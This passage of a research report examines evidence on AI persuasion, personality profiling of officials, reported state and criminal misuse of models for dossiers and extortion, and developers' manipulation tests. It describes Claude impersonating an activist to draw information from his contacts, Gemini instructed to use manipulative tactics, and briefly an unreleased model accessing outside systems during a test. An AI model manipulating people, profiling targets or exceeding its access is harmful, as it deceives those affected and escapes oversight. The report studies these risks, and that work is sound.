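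This shows that GPT-3 could write advertisements that appeal to different people, but not that either version works better than an ordinary advertisement. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies can't separate the benefit of a good match from the harm of a bad one.

Only their last study, with 297 people, compared personalised advertisements with generic ones. Each person had completed a personality questionnaire months earlier, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements for that person's most distinctive trait. On a scale up to $2,000, people said they would pay an average of $58 more for a weekend in Rome after reading the personalised version than after the generic one. They also rated it slightly more persuasive, with a standardised difference of 0.16. If the differences followed a normal distribution, about 56% of people would favour the personalised version. For Nike sneakers,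 neither difference was significant.

Even here, ChatGPT's instructions described something closer to a group than an individual. They named one trait and its level, such as low conscientiousness, so everyone with that label got an advertisement written from the same description. Matz and colleagues had tried supplying a fuller profile, but ChatGPT tended to write one sentence for each trait.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar result for politics. In two samples of 440 and 804 people, participants rated real Facebook advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness. The study again compared better matches with worse ones. It also measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, which may differ from whether the advertisements changed their views.

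### How accuracy limits the gain

The people in the Rome experiment had described their own personalities on a 30-item questionnaire, and their scores barely changed when they took it again. A profiler working from someone's writing would make many more mistakes, and each one could result in that person getting a message written for a different personality.

Suppose there are two arguments for a policy. Half the population would move 6 points after hearing the first and 4 after hearing the second, and the other half would do the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument moves people 5 points on average, and giving everyone their better argument moves them 6. A profile that correlates at .40 with the relevant trait puts 63% of people on the correct side of the median, so using it would move people

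0.63 × 6 + 0.37 × 4 = 5.26 points

The profile provides about a quarter of the gain that perfect knowledge would. In this simple case, a profile that is right with probability p provides a share 2p − 1 of that gain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged a correlation of .29 on Facebook posts, which gives a share of about 18%. The gain from perfect knowledge may also be small, if most people respond best to the same argument.

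### Debates with personal data

The most widely quoted result in favour of personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate a social or political question for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured on a five-point scale whether participants moved towards their opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who did not receive these facts.

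| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% combines two changes, since GPT-4 replaced the human and also received the data. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites it as the amount by which personalisation increases persuasion. Comparing the two GPT-4 conditions isolates the effect of the data. Their odds ratio is 1.812/1.219, or 1.49, so personal data raised the odds by about 49%. The P value for that comparison was .04, which implies a confidence interval from about 2% to nearly 120%, so the true gain could be trivial or very large.

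*Successive Training Stages* also describes 64.4% as GPT-4's success rate. That number is the 81.2% figure converted to a probability (1.812/(1 + 1.812) = .644). It estimates how often GPT-4 with personal data would be more persuasive than a human without it, excluding ties. The equivalent figure for personal data alone is 60%.

The effect may also be smaller than reported, because each GPT-4 condition had only 150 participants and small studies that just reach significance tend to overestimate effects. Salvi and colleagues found little difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data, though the content could still have differed. Participants also had to argue for an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to become more convinced of it. The results may not apply to an official who listens to a proposal without having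 just spent ten minutes arguing against it.

### Personalisation compared with everything else

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) settled much of this question for ordinary political issues. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them.

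For personalisation, models received each participant's initial opinion and an explanation of it in the participant's own words. Some versions also used nine demographic and political facts. Averaged across the methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
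| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Adding a second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Personalisation added another 0.43 points, about a twentieth as much. The 0.43 points cover knowledge of both the group and the individual.

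The experiments may still underestimate the value of knowing someone, because a model can learn about the other person during a conversation. If a participant says that she worries about her energy bills, the model can respond to that with or without a profile, so the experiments measured only the benefit of having information in advance. A profile could be more useful to someone who can send only one letter, though Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from demographic data in single messages either.

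Newer models are more persuasive for reasons that seem to have little to do with profiles. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 competed against people who had done well at major international debating competitions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

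The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. This is good evidence that most of its advantage came from how much information it could supply.

### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

*How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements generally changed attitudes and intentions more than generic ones did. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* combined 41 studies and found that messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour.

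Both could be right. Personalised advertising uses much more than personality, for example by showing people products they have already looked at. It is also easier to change what people say they intend to do than what they do. In one study by Matz and colleagues, each of 320 people saw a single version of an advertisement and a political speech. They rated matching versions as more persuasive, but were not significantly more willing to spend or donate money.

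*The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* also found that people's digital traces, such as social media activity, predict only about 5% of the variation in personality. That corresponds to a correlation of .22, which is enough to place someone on the correct side of the median 57% of the time. In the example with two arguments, a profile this accurate would achieve only 14% of the possible gain.

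*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) offers little evidence on this question because only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly tested personalisation. The published version reports almost no average difference between models and human persuaders, with a standardised effect of 0.02, but the results varied a lot between studies. The newer contest with debaters is a better guide to how current models compare with people.

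Individual experiments have had mixed results on whether customising a message to the reader makes it more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than one generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes findings on both sides.

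One plausible explanation is that personalisation helps more with matters of taste. A model can promote a weekend in Rome to one person for its museums and to another for its nightlife, without having to change either person's mind. Whether to impose sanctions on China depends more on facts and consequences, which a model can explain to everyone in much the same way. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, GPT-4's generic messages about these sanctions moved people by 11.9 points and its targeted messages by 7.3.

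### Predicting which message someone will like

A persuader could also use a digital twin to test messages before sending them. Han, Devkota and colleagues tried this in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (2026) with 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who wanted to quit. Each smoker rated ten messages on a five-point scale for content, expected help with cravings, and expected help with quitting. The twin received a description of the smoker and seven of the rated messages, then predicted the ratings of the other three.

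The best twins matched the smoker's rating exactly 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Models without the smoker's earlier ratings reached at most 39%. When the researchers reduced the scale to positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time. But most of the real ratings were favourable, so a model that always answered "positive" would also have done fairly well on that measure.

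The paper is inconsistent about whether the simpler models were given the smokers' personal details. If they were, the twins' advantage came from the seven earlier ratings. As with the finance chiefs' optimism scores, there is no comparison with each person's own average.

Han and colleagues also used the twins to choose the best 5 to 25 messages, which people rated more highly than a random selection. But each smoker had rated only ten messages, so the researchers must have chosen messages for the group as a whole. They may have picked messages that most smokers like, without matching any to a particular person.

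### From a rating to a decision

Participants in the smoking study rated messages but did not have to quit. A smoker can rate a message as very helpful and keep smoking, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not capture a message's effect on behaviour.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues directly measured the gap between opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). They recruited 14,779 British adults and asked some of them to chat with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

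The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition but the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign it. The effects on opinions and on signing correlated at only .05 across 15 versions of the conversation in the first study, and at .18 across the eight strategies in the second.

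These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few versions. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −.47 to .55, so a moderate relationship is possible. But the result is still a good reason not to assume that a message people rate highly, or even one that changes their opinion, will change what they do.

The model changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A campaigner who wants signatures may therefore gain more from knowing who already agrees than from knowing anyone's personality. The experiments on personalised wording don't measure the value of knowing whom to approach.

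### MindGames and planning around one person

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the model all the personal data it had. But a negotiator often has to find out what the other side knows and wants before deciding what to say. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test this ability.

The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal affects three things, which might be safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and starts out preferring C.

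The persuader can't lie, and to win it has to reveal two particular facts, which depend on what the target already knows and cares about. For example, it might tell a target who values both speed and safety that option A speeds up development and that option C reduces safety. If it reveals everything, the target will choose option B.

The persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences in the revealed condition but had to ask about them in the hidden condition. The first target was a computer program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal according to the facts it had. A persuader that disclosed information at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time.

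OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games in the revealed condition but did no better than chance in the hidden one. Human persuaders won 22% of revealed games and 29% of hidden ones. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program being persuaded with people.

| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
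|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People playing assigned preferences | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People playing assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | Humans | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed in the hidden condition mostly because it revealed too many facts, an average of 5.3 per game. Humans revealed 2.5 and asked more questions. Yet o3 won about half of its hidden games against people acting on assigned preferences, although it asked them less than one question every two games.

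People are easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteer information and may go along with what the other player wants when two proposals seem equally good. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those hidden games. So o3 could persuade people without working out what they knew, which fits the evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

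Comparing the two conditions comes closest, in these experiments, to testing whether knowing the individual helps persuasion. The researchers assigned the program's preferences at random, so a persuader couldn't guess them from a stereotype. Knowing them raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. When people played assigned preferences, the rate rose from 51% to 66%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

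The 94% comes from only 18 games, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 99%. The researchers also excluded more than half of the games in that experiment, mostly because targets' first choices didn't match the preferences they had given in a survey. With looser exclusion criteria, the difference between o3's results in the hidden and revealed conditions was no longer significant.

These results also involve a much better profile than anyone could write from a leader's speeches. In the revealed condition with the program, o3 knew exactly which outcomes the target valued and which facts the target lacked. Knowing this is more like having the other side's briefing papers than knowing that a minister is low on agreeableness.

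The newest model with published results on the game appears to be o3, from April 2025. Current models are much better at long tasks that require planning, so o3's 6% is a poor guide to how they would do in the hidden condition.

### What carries over to officials

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and researchers generally paid them to read or talk. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people with AI may be getting them to engage at all. This obstacle is probably greater with a minister, whose staff decide which letters and visitors reach them.

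Officials also hold firmer positions on the issues they work on. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4's advantage with personal data fell to 64% on topics where people had strong opinions, and was no longer statistically significant. The sample for those topics was too small to show that the effect was weaker.

Knowing more about an issue may offer only modest protection against AI persuasion. In the contest with debaters, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. However, the better-informed participants were still members of the public, whose knowledge is very different from that of someone who has run a department for five years.

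An average shift in opinion may also be too small to change a single target's decision. Moving a million voters by a few points will change some votes, but a minister whose support for a treaty rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 still opposes it. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% did come to support it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. But the debaters had chosen those issues because they expected to argue them well, and nobody had to defend their new opinion to colleagues or voters.

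A minister usually has time to hear the other side before deciding. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, about 40% of the original effect remained. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. An official's advisers have the time and motive to check for false statistics that a participant alone at a computer might miss. Even a convinced minister may need the cabinet or the finance ministry to agree.

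Officials may be easier targets than the public in one respect. They explain their priorities in speeches, vote on related questions and publish their objections to proposals, so a model can learn much of what they want from a particular decision without asking them. MindGames suggests that this kind of information is more useful to a persuader than a general description of someone's personality. But the public record won't show which facts a minister doesn't know, or which objections are insincere.

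## Reported profiling of officials and other targets with AI

Intelligence agencies, propaganda contractors and criminals use language models to profile people they want to understand, influence, watch or extort. The public evidence comes from a few interviews with officials, leaked company documents, and AI developers' reports on accounts they have banned. These sources contain plenty of detail about the targets but almost no information on whether the profiles were accurate.

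### The CIA's virtual leaders

In January 2025 The New York Times reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. According to the story, which The Star republished, the agency's analysts build profiles of leaders from spies' intelligence and public information, and the chatbot helps with that work. It is unclear from the story whether the chatbot itself uses the spies' intelligence.

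Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised the tool as a "fantastic example" of an app the agency had deployed quickly and cheaply. None of the officials in the story said how accurate it was or mentioned testing it. Nover reports in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* that the agency gave no other details, such as which technology it used or whether contractors were involved.

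Mulchandani had sounded more cautious about generative AI in May 2024, when the chatbot was already in development. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports his view that such models are best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. He also said that analysts need to know for certain where information comes from. That is harder when the answer is given in a president's voice. If the virtual president refuses a ceasefire, the analyst can't tell whether the refusal comes from an intercepted call, an old speech or the model's guess unless the tool lists its sources.

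The CIA is better placed than any university to test such a tool, because it sometimes learns afterwards what a leader said in private. It may have tested one and kept the results secret.

Contractors are more open about their work. Rhombus Power told Bajak that its system had predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty four months in advance. The system based this forecast on news, satellite images and other data, so it provides little evidence about profiling Vladimir Putin. It is also a single forecast, and to judge the 80% figure, a client would need to know how many of the other events Rhombus gave 80% happened.

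The CIA doesn't plan to wait for proof before adopting AI. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a "risk-free approach" to new technology doesn't exist. That attitude is sensible for a tool that translates documents, because a fluent reader soon notices mistakes, but it is harder to justify for profiling, where an error can go unnoticed for years.

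### GoLaxy's files on politicians

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official now at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing data company. An institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. A disgruntled employee seems to have leaked the files, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

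Goldstein first read the GoLaxy documents by pasting chunks of the Chinese text into a language model, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. He then took them to Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist who was "very skeptical" at first. Goldstein and Benson have since released the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so others can check their reading.

*The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune, presents the two researchers' reading of the documents. They describe a system that mines social media to build psychological profiles of people's values, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, then uses fake personas to hold conversations tailored to each person. They acknowledge that the documents contain no examples of these conversations.

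The best-known finding is that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 members of the US Congress, but readers of the documents disagree about whom the profiles covered. The New York Times describes 117 current and former members and says all the representatives listed were Republicans. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) calls them sitting lawmakers. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analysed the same archive and found a dashboard with data on all members of the *117th* Congress, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

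The 117th Congress sat from January 2021 to January 2023 and had 535 voting members. Someone may have mistaken the number of the Congress for a number of people, or the archive may contain both a short list and a full one. A list of 117 Republicans would suggest that GoLaxy had picked targets, while data on the whole Congress could be a bulk download from public websites. The New York Times found nothing in the documents about how detailed the American profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them.

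Doublethink Lab counted 170 files on individual Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. Each lists the person's party, jobs, birthplace, residence, education and religion, with a short biography, much as an encyclopedia article would. The files cover a politician's social background, but as The Online Citizen describes them, they have no entries for traits, motives or decision-making habits.

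In a separate project, GoLaxy aimed to process at least 50,000 news articles and classify the people in them as hardline, friendly, swing or neutral. A model could probably do this well, since models can place parties on policy issues much as experts do. The classification would be more useful for the thousands of lesser-known people GoLaxy wanted to include than for leading politicians, because most newspaper readers in Taiwan could already say which of those politicians are hostile to Beijing.

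GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It told The New York Times that its products use mainly open-source data, "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". That wording does not rule out collecting officials' data as part of a larger set. After reporters contacted the company, it removed references to its government work from its website. Former American officials told the newspaper that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese security agencies. This is stronger evidence of who its clients are than of what its tools can do.

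On results, GoLaxy's documents claim only that its system had "already produced certain political effects". Some of the archive seems to be pitch material for senior figures at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it's natural that the company spoke well of itself. The outside evidence is thin:

- **Hong Kong.** GoLaxy says it filtered 180,000 Twitter accounts to find about 3,000 key people around the time of the 2020 national security law. Nobody has measured whether its messages changed any of their opinions.
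- **Covid.** The company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies. Public opposition eventually forced the government to drop them.
- **Taiwan.** GoLaxy recommended messages to exploit political divisions before the 2024 election. The party that Beijing opposed kept the presidency but lost ground, and former officials and experts disagree about whether the effort contributed.
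- **United States.** American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign there.

Doublethink Lab identified only four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran, although the documents describe coordinating hundreds. According to the documents, creating convincing fake accounts in bulk was a bottleneck.

A leak from a second Chinese company, Geedge Networks, includes minutes and progress reports, which are usually more candid than a sales pitch. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found that Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's locations, browsing and social ties to predict what "harmful" individuals would do next. By 2024 the researchers were complaining of a chip shortage and moving towards simpler databases of facts and connections. Benson and Goldstein say that the system's capabilities are unclear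 and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope.

### Cases that AI developers have disclosed

AI developers can see what users type, so their reports on banned accounts are often more specific than leaked plans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. The users of several accounts had profiled named people with Anthropic's model Claude.

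| Targets | What the users had Claude do | Who Anthropic thinks was responsible | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 members of the European Parliament, journalists and UN experts | Research them and write personal files | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Anthropic can't confirm that the files reached anyone |
| Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures | Fill in templates on their China-related activities, scandals and weak points | A group aligned with the Chinese government | None reported |
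| People in Syria with possible access to Uyghur army units | Look for money troubles or family separation, and draft recruitment messages | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Attempted recruitment, outcome not reported |
| Dozens of people in Iran | Write psychological dossiers from about 52,000 messages | People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | None reported for the dossiers |
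| Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Add public information to an existing target list | A group linked to Iran | None reported |

Most of these users asked about scandals, debts and relatives rather than personality scores. Such information can be used to put pressure on someone whatever their personality. A model that is poor at inferring the Big Five traits could still be useful for this, since much of the work is finding and organising facts. These facts are also easier to check than claims about someone's motives, though a false rumour of a scandal may be enough to harm the target.

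The dossiers on people in Iran come closest to psychological profiling. They drew on private conversations, which are closer than an official's speeches to the personal, unrehearsed text that worked best in the questionnaire studies. But some of the targets thought they were talking to an activist they knew. The users had told Claude to copy his style from about 8,400 of his posts and chat with his contacts from his account. The targets may have told a friend more than they would tell a stranger, or told an opposition activist what they thought he wanted to hear. Anthropic doesn't report anyone checking the dossiers against the people they described.

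In another case, a commercial surveillance firm gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account at the pilot stage. Confidence ratings like these were informative for openly partisan Americans, but they may be less so for people who hide their views because they fear arrest.

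Anthropic tries to measure uplift, which it defines here by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an operation. Uplift is different from accuracy, as the religious-affairs case shows. A single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once needed many teams of analysts. Even at 2,000 a month, one person working eight hours a day for 20 days would have less than five minutes to check each one. The office clearly saved labour, but such quick checks would also leave clear room for mistakes.

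The company also rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which tracks how far their content spreads. It put the operation that profiled the European lawmakers in category three because its posts appeared on several platforms. That rating mostly reflects the social media campaign. A lobbyist might change a vote by using one of the personal files in a private meeting, without spreading anything online.

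Criminals have used models in similar ways. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a hacker who let Claude choose which data to steal and how to write "psychologically targeted extortion demands". Claude also analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. That Anthropic report, from August 2025, also lists a separate case of "victim profiling" from stolen data. Victims may pay simply because the hacker has their files, so a record of payments wouldn't show that the psychological targeting helped.

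OpenAI's main case is a single ChatGPT account that *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* links to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who tried to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused to help, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned of wider operations against critics at home and abroad because the user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on them. Such reports can reveal a lot, but officials write them partly to impress their superiors.

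### What developers can't see

The operators in the OpenAI case also ran Chinese models on their own computers, in part to monitor and profile targets. OpenAI has no access to those conversations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that users may use different models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only part of it.

An operation can continue out of an AI company's view after the company bans the account behind it. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards and could write a dossier on the user of any phone number. The finished system ran on local models, and Anthropic's ban didn't affect it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that other users had also moved to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards (*Governments are turning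 to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). He said AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so counting them can't show how common profiling is. A rise in cases from one report to the next can't show that profiling is becoming more common either, because the company may have become better at finding them.

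Under President Biden, US intelligence tracked foreign influence campaigns before the 2024 election but never assessed whether they worked. Officials told Defense One that this was because an assessment would have meant searching through Americans' social media posts.

### Why people may keep using inaccurate profiles

A security service might keep paying for profiles that don't work, because it may have no way of finding out that they don't. Suppose a system examines a million people, of whom 1,000 will help to organise a protest. It correctly flags 800 of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, or about 50,000 people. More than 98% of the people it flags will then have no part in organising the protest.

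A negotiator who relied on a profile that bad would soon be embarrassed, but a police force can question everyone flagged and, when most of them never protest, conclude that the questioning worked. Benson and Goldstein similarly argue, in discussing Geedge, that even inaccurate predictions can increase repression by drawing in harmless people and frightening others.

Attempts to influence officials are just as easy to misjudge. If 10% of members of the European Parliament would change their position on Sudan over a year for their own reasons, about two of the 18 profiled members would do so even if nobody used their files. Whoever commissioned the files could still take credit for both changes.

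## How AI developers and regulators now test for manipulation

Developers often ban an account only after the user has done much of the work. Before releasing a model, they can also test how well it manipulates people and add safeguards if it does so too well. Developers disagree about whether to track manipulation this way. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own list five months later.

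### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures and what it does when a model reaches a given level. In the first version, OpenAI graded four categories of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also lists "research categories", where it is still working out how harm might happen and how to test for it. Persuasion is on neither list. OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A plan to win over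 a minister would often count as lobbying, so the limits on lobbying cover part of the problem.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Persuading the public doesn't fit the last condition well, because it usually works slowly and people can hear the other side later.

The decision may not be final, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This followed a cybersecurity test in which an unreleased model accessed outside systems. That incident had nothing to do with persuasion, so there is no particular reason to expect the category back.

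### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

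Google DeepMind could still release a model that reached the threshold, but it would first have to make a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society can defend itself. It says the threshold, which it calls "exploratory", may change substantially.

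The wording fits a chatbot that talks to many people much better than it fits a profile of one official. A lobbyist might have a model write a file on a minister and then use it to persuade the minister in person. The minister would never interact with the model, so on a literal reading the threshold wouldn't apply, however good the file was. The harm also has to be severe. Changing one minister's mind about a war could meet that condition, but changing it about a procurement contract probably wouldn't.

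### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to a statement by the chapter's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four dangers that these providers must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each danger they identify, providers must write scenarios of how it could cause harm, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again.

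OpenAI signed the code in 2025, so it has agreed to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

The code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of "high-stakes decision-makers", including by personalised targeting. This is much closer to profiling a minister than Google DeepMind's threshold is. But the code largely lets developers choose their own tests. A company could test its model on paid volunteers who know nothing about a minister's job, and it would then have to argue that the result applies to ministers.

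### Google DeepMind's test on 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test a developer has published. The test put Gemini 3 Pro through nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India.

They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Persuading someone with relevant facts and sound reasons doesn't count. By this definition, manipulation can do harm even when it fails, so they measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

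Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. It might concern a national policy, how to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to prefer. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- **Manipulative model.** Gemini argued for one side and had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Goal-only model.** Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
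- **Cards.** The participant turned over cards with short written arguments for one side and didn't talk to a model.

Each conversation lasted at least five turns from each side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a small bonus. The petitions, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers disclosed this at the end.

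| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became stronger | Both models beat the cards | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative model did best | The goal-only model did worse than the cards |
| View switched sides | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | The manipulative model beat the other two |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Both beat the cards | No significant difference | No significant difference |
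| Put bonus money behind the view | No significant difference | Both beat the cards | No significant difference |

The study measures how far a model can shift ordinary people's opinions, and Gemini often shifted them more than cards did. But the cards are a weak comparison, because conversations persuaded people more than short messages did in the British experiments described earlier. Some of Gemini's advantage therefore probably comes from the conversation itself, which would also help an honest adviser.

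Comparing the two models isolates manipulation better. An AI judge found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the manipulative model's replies about public policy, and in 8.8% of the goal-only model's. Yet the two did about equally well at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign petitions, which fits the earlier evidence that models persuade mostly by supplying information. A developer therefore can't judge how persuasive a model is by counting its manipulative replies, even though that would cost much less than recruiting 10,000 people.

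Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it attacked other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These correlations don't show that fear backfires, because the model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

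The money results also need careful interpretation. In the finance experiments, participants could stake a bonus on their chosen investments, with a chance that it would double, stay the same or halve. If the three outcomes were equally likely, the stake would grow by 17% on average, so accepting would be reasonable and not a sign of harm. The researchers could not ethically have run a much better test, since a realistic one would mean talking people into losing money. Regulators face this difficulty generally, because the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which experiments must avoid.

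Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States. If results from Britain are a poor guide to India, results from paid volunteers are unlikely to be a good guide to finance ministers. The funds and supplements were invented, so the volunteers had no history with them, and at least in the policy experiments they were not allowed to leave the browser window to check what they were told.

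The study also did not test personalised manipulation or the use of a model to write material for influence campaigns, both of which Akbulut and colleagues name as gaps.

### What the result meant for release

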